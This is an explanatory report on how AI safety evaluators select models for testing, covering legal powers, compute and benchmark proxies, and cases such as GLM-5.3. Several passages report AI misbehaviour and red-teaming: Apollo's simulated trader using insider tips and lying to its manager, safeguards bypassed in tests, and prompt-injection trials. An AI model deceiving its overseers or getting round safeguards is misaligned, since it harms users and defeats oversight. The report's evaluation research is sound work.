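# How safety evaluators choose which AI models to test, and what the choice misses

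## Who tests AI models, and why they have to choose

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do dangerous things, whether its protections against misuse hold, and how it behaves when it acts with little supervision. Developers run these tests themselves, but since 2023 a growing number of outside bodies, usually called third-party evaluators, have run them too, because a developer has an interest in a good result. These evaluators can examine only a small part of what developers produce, so they have to choose, and much of what the public learns about the dangers of particular models depends on how they choose.

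Most of the models at issue are general-purpose systems that produce text and computer code. Each consists of weights, which are numbers learned by training on very large amounts of text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it, for example by fine-tuning, which is a much shorter round of further training on chosen examples. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights and let customers use the model only through a website or an application programming interface (API), a connection over which other software can send it requests. An evaluator can download an open-weight model without asking anyone, but needs at least an account to test a closed-weight model that is on sale. To test a model that has not been released, it needs either the developer's consent or the legal power to require access.

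### What each evaluator may demand

Few evaluators have such a power. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, is one of the largest government testers but has no regulatory authority, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Companies voluntarily let it test models before release. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, a model that the developer Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. Accounts differ on how much companies tell the institute. The Star reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while the institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both may be right if companies describe their methods in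 outline but withhold the details.

The American counterpart has changed its name twice. It was first the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with President Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). Under each name, the centre has depended on developers' consent. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its duties as making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations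 of risks such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, and assessing both American systems and those of adversaries.

The US government can do much more than its testing centre, CAISI. During 2026 the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT 5.6. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says CAISI was only peripherally involved in those decisions. The officials who could hold back models were mostly not the staff who test them.

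This lack of formal power is typical. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical bodies that focused on evaluations and had no regulatory powers. It also recorded a resulting criticism, that an institute working so closely with industry may lose some of its impartiality. Australia, Canada, China, France, India and Singapore have set up similar bodies.

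In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Office has been able to compel access to models since 2 August 2026. The office is a department of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds for an evaluation. The office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information it has already demanded is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers on the scale of the whole Union, in particular after an alert from its panel of scientists. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

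Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), "access" can mean much more than an ordinary customer's account. The Commission may ask for the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market while it investigates. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

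These powers are new, and Article 92 does not oblige the office to test any particular model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The office began with formal requests for information, sending the first to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

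Non-profit evaluators cannot compel developers to give them access to models. They can download open weights, buy access like any customer, or accept a developer's invitation on the developer's terms. Among them, METR studies what AI models can do when they work on their own, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, SaferAI assesses how companies manage risk, and Epoch AI collects data on models and measures their abilities. Commercial firms do similar work for clients. In its first months, UK AISI brought in the security company Trail of Bits and the AI company Faculty AI. Such a firm sees what its client has arranged for it to see. The AI Office may also appoint outside experts, who then work under the Commission's powers. Before appointing them, it must consider any contracts they have had with model providers over at least the previous 12 months, which may be awkward for testers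 who make their living from such contracts.

### What a test consists of

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes four main kinds of test that evaluators use. Automated question sets are the cheapest. The evaluator gives the model a fixed list of questions, and a second language model marks the answers against a rubric written by subject experts. Evaluators use scores from human experts to calibrate the marking. In one early exercise, the institute gave 101 microbiology questions to a series of models and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Question sets cover many topics quickly, but they do not resemble the way people use a model, and the institute advises against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

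In an agent task, the model works through a problem in many steps. The evaluator places it in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent must find a piece of text, the flag, hidden in a target computer system. Scoring is easy because the agent either finds the flag or does not. Harder tasks combine many steps. In 2026, for example, UK AISI tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours.

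In expert red-teaming, specialists may probe the model on the steps of a defined scenario, such as a particular crime, or give it a broad goal ("make a lot of money") and see how far it gets. This reveals much more about the model than a question set does, but it takes up the time of scarce specialists, and they usually run each scenario only once.

The most laborious kind of test is the human uplift study, which measures whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. UK AISI's early work with Trail of Bits concluded that models might help novices with a limited number of hacking tasks. The AI Safety Institute (2024) acknowledged that this finding rested on the judgement of cybersecurity experts, and that nobody had measured how people did without a model. An uplift study would include that comparison, but such studies take so long to design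 and run that no evaluator can do one for every danger.

Evaluators use these methods to test three things about a model. Tests of ability, such as the microbiology questions and the network attack, measure the best it can do. Tests of safeguards measure how well refusals, filters and access rules withstand someone determined to get past them. In the spring of 2026, UK AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Tests of behaviour examine what the model does without being told to. Apollo Research built a simulated company in which a model traded shares. It told the model that insider trading was illegal, put it under pressure to perform, and then gave it a tip about a coming merger. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time, and it frequently lied when its simulated manager asked about inside information.

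A good result in a published evaluation that covers only one of these three is weak evidence about the other two. A model may know a great deal about pathogens but reliably refuse to share it, so the danger depends on how long it keeps refusing. Another may have weak safeguards but little dangerous knowledge to share.

A poor score on a test of ability may also reflect a poor attempt by the tester. Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's full ability. It includes wording the questions well, adjusting the model's settings, fine-tuning it for the task, breaking its safeguards so that it stops refusing, and building a better scaffold. UK AISI's staff wrote in 2024 that they had a long way to go before they could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might. Elicitation can also inflate a model's score if the evaluator tunes it on the test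 tasks, so careful testers use separate tasks for tuning and testing.

Evaluators test a model in a particular configuration, with a given scaffold, tools, safeguards and computing budget. Changing any of these may change the result. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate what a model could do in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

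### More models than testers

In February 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) wrote that it "does not currently have the capacity to undertake evaluations of all released models". It had two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations at the time.

The AI Security Institute has since grown to more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding a year, and in October 2026 HM Treasury announced a further £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). No other government tester with published figures is close to that size. Estimates of CAISI's budget vary. Congress allocated it $10 million, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gave $11 million, with a request for $28 million in fiscal year 2027. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put the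 operating budget at $15 million. At the exchange rate in The Star's report, the AI Security Institute's annual funding is about $88 million, between six and nine times CAISI's budget.

The EU has the strongest powers and a small team to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the team at 36 people. In a parliamentary reply reported by Agence Europe in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the Commission gave a slightly higher figure of over 40 people in the AI safety unit, out of more than 140 in the office.

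More money would help only up to a point, because the people who can do this work can earn more elsewhere. Outside its senior leadership, UK AISI pays up to £145,000 a year. The AI Office has advertised posts at $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Not all the staff in these totals test models, either. UK AISI staff also advise ministers and research how to control AI systems, and CAISI staff also write guidelines and help industry draft standards.

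The number of models depends on what counts as a new one. Anyone with modest equipment can fine-tune an open-weight model and publish the result, so the total has no natural limit. Even the count for well-known developers grows quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. UK AISI's most thorough tests can take several weeks for one model, so a developer can release a replacement soon after testers finish with the original. Each replacement may have new tools or safeguards that also need testing.

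UK AISI's technical staff has roughly quadrupled since 2024, but its coverage of released models may not have grown in proportion, because the tests that matter most have become longer and more expensive over the same period.

### Five steps to a published result

Before a reader can learn anything from an independent test of a model, five things have to happen.

1. An evaluator notices the model. This is trivial for a major launch. It is much less likely for a fine-tuned copy on a download site, or for a model that a company uses only on its own premises.
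2. The evaluator judges it risky enough to be worth the time. UK AISI has made this estimate from, among other things, the amount of computation that went into training and how many people would be able to use the model.
3. The evaluator gets access, by download, purchase, agreement or legal order. Access also comes in degrees, and a tester who can only send questions through an API cannot do what one with the weights can.
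4. The evaluator tests the model at some depth. That may mean a few days of automated questions or several weeks of expert work, and a dangerous ability that the second would find may escape the first.
5. Someone reports the result. UK AISI has said from the start that it would publish only a selection of its findings, and it shares some work only with certain government agencies and companies. In the United States, Senator Ted Budd's office (2026) argued in June that making such findings open benefits later researchers.

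Losses at each step compound quickly. If, for illustration, four in five models got through each of the five steps, only about a third would get through them all (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The true proportions are unknown, and they surely differ between a flagship model from a large company and a hobbyist's altered copy.

The published results also cover a skewed sample of models. An evaluator that looks for the most capable systems will publish mostly about those, and one that relies on developers' consent will publish mostly about companies that give it. Someone who reads only the published results can't easily correct for this, because they can't tell why a model has no report. The evaluators may never have heard of it, thought it harmless, or failed to get access. They may also have tested it, found something serious, and told only the developer.

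## Ranking models by training compute and benchmark scores

In February 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute was choosing models by training compute and expected accessibility, but it called these measures proxies and hoped to develop more rigorous estimates. By October 2024 it had described a narrower search, saying that in its first year it had concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones at general-purpose work. It admitted that this "could miss other systems that may pose risk", and said it wanted a way to recognise which models might bring a worrying jump in ability.

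By July 2026 UK AISI was choosing at least some models by their rank in a single dangerous capability. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute picked Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro because each was a candidate to lead open-weight models in cyber ability when it came out. It planned to add Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, once the model's weights were public. Under this rule a model can qualify for testing without being near the top overall. But evaluators need a rough idea of each model's hacking ability before they can apply the rule, and they usually get it from training compute or benchmark scores.

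### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Its main advantage is that it is available early. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and an outsider can often estimate the amount without running the model. Evaluators can expect compute to predict ability because of regularities called scaling laws. Over many training runs, a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as compute rises, and models that predict text better tend to do better at most other tasks.

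For the main training run, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute, D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text, and N is the number of weights the model uses for each token. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes 2, because the computer multiplies by each weight once and adds the result to a running total. Working backwards through the model to find how each weight should change takes about 4 more.

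DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights, but only 37 billion of them are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's weights, instead of only the active ones, would make the estimate 18 times too high. Z.ai reported 40 billion active weights and 28.5 trillion training tokens for GLM-5, a 2026 model and the first in the series that includes GLM-5.2. That gives about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly twice DeepSeek-V3's figure.

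The accuracy of these estimates depends on the numbers that developers publish, and developers of leading closed-weight models now seldom publish them. Secondary accounts can be badly wrong even about an open-weight model. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes GLM-5.3 as having 320 billion parameters, while the download page lists 753 billion.

The formula also leaves out post-training, the source of much recent progress. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of post-training, the model attempts many tasks and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per active weight and learning from it takes about 6, for a total of 8. Training a model the size of GLM-5, with 40 billion active weights, on a trillion of these tokens would use 8 × (40 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP,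 less than 5% of the compute used in the main run. This could change the model's abilities considerably while barely affecting its rank by compute.

### What the legal thresholds count

Legislators have used training compute to decide which models are subject to extra requirements. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The total covers everything the developer does before release to make the model more capable, including generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as benchmark results and the number of users.

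California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes both integer and floating-point operations, and it covers the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer applies after the original training run. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

DeepSeek-V3's main training run used about a third of the compute set by the EU threshold and a thirtieth of that set by California's. GLM-5's training compute comes to about two-thirds of the EU threshold before any post-training. Z.ai would have needed about ten trillion tokens of reinforcement learning to make up the difference that way alone, assuming the compute per token worked out above. Specialised biology models generally fall below both thresholds.

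A fixed compute threshold works well in law because a company can tell in advance which duties it will have. It is much less useful to an evaluator choosing among many models, because it doesn't rank the models on either side. It also becomes outdated as developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of each operation, which makes the best model just below 10²⁵ FLOP more capable every year.

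### How CAISI turns test results into a single score

Benchmarks measure ability more directly than training compute does. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, and developers usually publish a table of scores on the day they release a model. But raw scores are hard to combine, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and not every model is tested on every one. Every good model may score 95% on one benchmark, while the best score on another is 30%.

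CAISI deals with this by borrowing a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best match the record of successes and failures. A model can get a score even if it wasn't given every test, because the other models' results show how hard the tests it did take were.

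Under this formula, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e raised to the power θ − δ. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio is the same on every task. CAISI reports abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to ten times the odds of success.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and V4 Pro a score of 800. The 460-point gap implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, and on one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, about 61%. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the true odds ratio is probably between about 11 and 18.

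The differences in raw scores are much smaller. On PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 got 78% and V4 Pro 44%, a ratio of 4.5 in the odds. This can still be consistent with the estimate of 14 times the odds, because averaging over tasks of mixed difficulty hides part of the gap. For example, if a benchmark has two tasks, and the weaker model solves one 90% of the time and the other 2% of the time, its average is 46%. A model with 14 times the odds on each task would solve them about 99% and 22% of the time, for an average of 61%. The odds computed from the two averages differ by less than a factor of two. The 14-fold estimate therefore applies to single tasks and is a poor guide to how much more dangerous a model is.

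CAISI used the simplest version of the method, in which one number describes everything a model can do. It says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. That is reasonable if models improve at everything more or less together. But CAISI gave equal weight to cyber tasks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so a model that was unusually good at hacking for its general level would get a middling score.

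### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of benchmarks

DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed about how capable V4 Pro is. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
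|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | rewriting programs | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
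| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, including all three in mathematics, and came close on two more. It fell far behind only on the tests in the first three rows, which largely account for the overall gap of 199 points, or about a threefold difference in odds. Whether V4 Pro was two months behind or eight therefore depends heavily on how much weight those three tests deserve.

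There is a good case for giving CAISI's results a lot of weight. DeepSeek chose which results to publish, whereas CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Two of the three tests use tasks that are not public, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on them, even by accident. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out mistakes in its own set-up.

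CAISI built PortBench itself, and outsiders cannot check the test because they cannot see it. V4 Pro's hacking score is partly an estimate based on a subset of the tasks. CAISI also ran every model in the same simple agent software with fixed token budgets. This is fair in one sense, but it may penalise a model whose developer tuned it for different software. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably for similar reasons. Reproducing a score on a question-and-answer test such as GPQA-Diamond does not show whether the agent tests were set up well.

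UK AISI also tested V4 Pro, using different tasks. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, V4 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In UK AISI's 32-step network attack, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new. These results support CAISI's view that V4 Pro was further behind in cyber ability than DeepSeek's table suggested. They don't settle the question for mathematics or science, where CAISI's own figures are close to DeepSeek's account.

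V4 Pro's main attraction was its price, which neither proxy takes into account. UK AISI estimated that one long run at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised rates. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would not help with a step that V4 Pro can never complete, but they could matter a great deal for one it completes occasionally. The institute's original criterion of accessibility should probably include price.

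### GLM-5.2, a stronger hacker than its overall rank implied

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a useful check on general rankings, because two government testers measured its hacking ability and one of them also ranked it overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, but its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, then only four months old.

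The table collects the estimates for both Chinese models.

| Tester | Model | What it measured | Closest earlier model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro | overall ability | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | cyber ability | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
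| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

A two-month difference is too small to rely on much by itself, but the testers' agreement on short tasks makes it more believable. The long attack is harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled, and UK AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain such a long plan. UK AISI treated this result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had only a few such simulated networks. It also thought its tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it had made no special effort to tune its set-up for them.

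CAISI's rankings of the two models are not fully comparable either. Its results table for GLM-5.2 contains no abstract-reasoning test, although V4 Pro had done badly on one, and it adds ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI also used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. A difference of that size could easily change the order of models with similar scores.

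Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2's coding ability, placing it between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but published no results on cyber benchmarks. For triage, that omission may be the most important fact about the model. An evaluator working only from the launch table could have guessed at its hacking ability from the coding scores, since the skills overlap, but not very accurately. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 Pro 44%, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet GLM-5.2 appeared to be ahead on the hacking challenges, with 39% against an estimated 32%.

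CAISI also tested behavior that a ranking by ability doesn't cover, and on which two models with the same score could differ. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added well-known tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused when working as an agent on ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious intent. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded in hijacking it through text planted in emails, calendar entries or documents. Refusals offer limited protection in an open-weight model, because anyone who runs their own copy can remove them.

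### GLM-5.3 and the limits of counting compute

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai had in effect tested the compute proxy by holding the main training run fixed and changing only what came after.

Z.ai reported large gains from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, and the largest were in the more dangerous skills. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known software flaws, the score rose from 77.2 to 84.5. On ExploitBench, it more than doubled, from 24.4 to 54.4. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 attack-building tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 within two hours per task, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. An evaluator that ranked models by the compute used in their main training run would have ranked the two equally.

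The EU and Californian definitions include post-training, so in principle a count based on them would include the change. The model card gives no figure for the compute Z.ai used, but as the earlier arithmetic showed, even a very large programme of practice may add only a few per cent to the total.

Accounts differ on how the ability arose. Z.ai calls it "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected as post-training grew. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Both can be true if Z.ai meant to make the model better at finding flaws and it became better at exploiting them than planned. Z.ai may also have taught the model to persist with long technical jobs in general, including attacking software. The card offers some support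 for this, since GLM-5.3's score on Terminal Bench 3.0, which is not a hacking test, rose even more steeply, from 4.6 to 28.3.

If the ability came mostly from practice at hacking, asking the developer what it had trained the model on would have given evaluators a good early warning. If it came mostly from general persistence, the developer might not have known about the ability until it ran the tests.

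#### Would a general ranking have caught it?

The same model card gives scores for Kimi K3, which nearly tied with GLM-5.3 on two software benchmarks. GLM-5.3 scored 88.2 on Terminal Bench 2.1 and 66.9 on DeepSWE, while Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and 67.5. But on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours and Kimi K3 solved 36. Anyone who ranked the two models by these coding scores would have missed an almost threefold difference in building attacks.

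Some of that difference comes from speed. Z.ai adjusted the time limits to how fast each model produces text, using rates of 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. At those rates, GLM-5.3 could write up to about 830,000 tokens in two hours, and Kimi K3 would need nearly six hours to write that much. Given six hours, Kimi K3 solved 70 tasks, which reduces GLM-5.3's lead from nearly three to one to about three to two on roughly equal amounts of text. The first ratio is more relevant to an attacker with little time, and the second to one with plenty.

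The company selling the model produced all these numbers, but other testers have since confirmed the general picture. CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September 2026, found GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute reported at the end of October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result for any openly available model, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

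Testers agree less on how far GLM-5.3 trailed closed-weight models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, ranks it first among open-weight models on an index of cyber benchmarks, at the level closed-weight models had reached six to seven months earlier. The gap looks smaller on ExploitBench alone, where Z.ai's score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3 is not far below the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was only four months older. The two figures come from different set-ups, and Z.ai's may be slightly high, since its score for GLM-5.2 was 3 points above CAISI's. Even so, a model can be half a year behind on an average of hacking skills and much closer in the skill that most worries an evaluator.

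#### The delay before the weights came out

Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its protections. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The weights appeared on the download site Hugging Face on 28 August according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), or on 25 August according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

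Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Critics told Baptista and Chen that such protections are harder to enforce once other people can download and alter a model. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells competing models, but the result is consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits when acting as an agent.

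Whichever date is used, CAISI published its assessment about three weeks after the weights came out. By then, nobody could withdraw the model. An independent result could have influenced the release only during the two-week delay, which the developer's own benchmark scores had prompted.

### What each proxy can rank

Training compute is most useful for ranking models when the gap in compute is large. A model trained with a hundred times more compute than another of the same generation will very likely be more capable at most things, and an evaluator can know this months before release. When the gap is less than a factor of two or three, how well each developer used its data and post-training can easily matter more. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are the extreme case, because they share a main training run but their exploit test scores differ by more than a factor of two.

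Benchmarks rank similar models much better than training compute does, as long as the tests are hard enough and cover the danger in question. Many are too easy. In CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, all five models scored 95% or more on each of the three mathematics benchmarks, so those tests could hardly separate them. On ExploitBench, scores ranged from 21% to 57%. A ranking meant to identify models with dangerous hacking abilities should give most of its weight to tests like ExploitBench, even though they take longer to run.

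Evaluators also have the least evidence about a model when it is new, which is when they have to decide whether to test it. In their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, CAISI and UK AISI had only ExploitBench's 41 tasks from which to estimate the model's overall cyber ability. The estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models, and the tasks covered only one part of hacking.

Applied mechanically, the selection rules give different results for Z.ai's models. GLM-5.2 would probably have fallen below the EU's compute threshold, if its base model took about as much computation to train as GLM-5's. A rule of testing only models that match the best overall would also have excluded GLM-5.2, because it was six months behind them. A rule of testing the open-weight model likely to be best at hacking would have selected both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but for GLM-5.2 someone would first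 have had to run the cyber tests that Z.ai had not reported.

In practice CAISI tested both. It finished its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after release, and published the findings nine days later (CAISI, 2026). By then Z.ai was a listed company that had released a series of strong models, so evaluators had good reason to watch its next releases. An equally capable model from an unknown developer would have had the same compute and could have had the same scores, but it is much less certain that anyone would have run the tests.

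## Open, closed and unreleased models

The way a developer releases a model determines when outsiders can first test it and how much anyone can do about what they find. GLM-5.2's weights had been available for anyone to download for 22 days when CAISI finished testing the model, so nothing CAISI found could have changed who had it. If Z.ai had sold GLM-5.2 only as a service, a bad result on the same day would have been far more useful, because the company could have tightened its filters, cut off abusive customers or withdrawn the model.

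| Release mode | When outsiders can first test without an invitation | What a bad result can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published at once | On release day | How defenders prepare, and the developer's next model |
| Service first, weights later | When the service opens | Whether and when the weights come out |
| Closed service | When the service opens | Filters, customer access and the model itself |
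| Selected customers only | Never | Who else gets the model |
| Internal use only | Never | How the company uses and contains the model |

Testers can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission only after the weights are published. Until then, the developer can refuse access as easily as one that never plans to publish its weights. The EU's AI Office has powers to compel access, but American and British testers need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

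### Executive Order 14409

The main American scheme for testing models before release comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models meet that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

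Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and they can jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early and use it to protect critical infrastructure. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence or permit before a company releases a model.

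The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the other trusted partners, and that may happen well before the model goes on public sale. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Since UK AISI's most thorough tests can take several weeks, 30 days is probably enough for one serious round of testing but leaves little time to fix a problem and test again.

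The order's threshold depends on hacking ability alone. A model with alarming knowledge of pathogens but ordinary hacking skills would not meet it. CAISI, which also tests for biological dangers, has no named role. The order mentions CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only as one of the bodies officials should consult.

### What companies heard about the framework

On 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, a White House official confirmed that the White House had finished the framework on time (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials described the final version to companies in private meetings, and most of what outsiders know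 about it comes from people who attended those meetings or heard about them.

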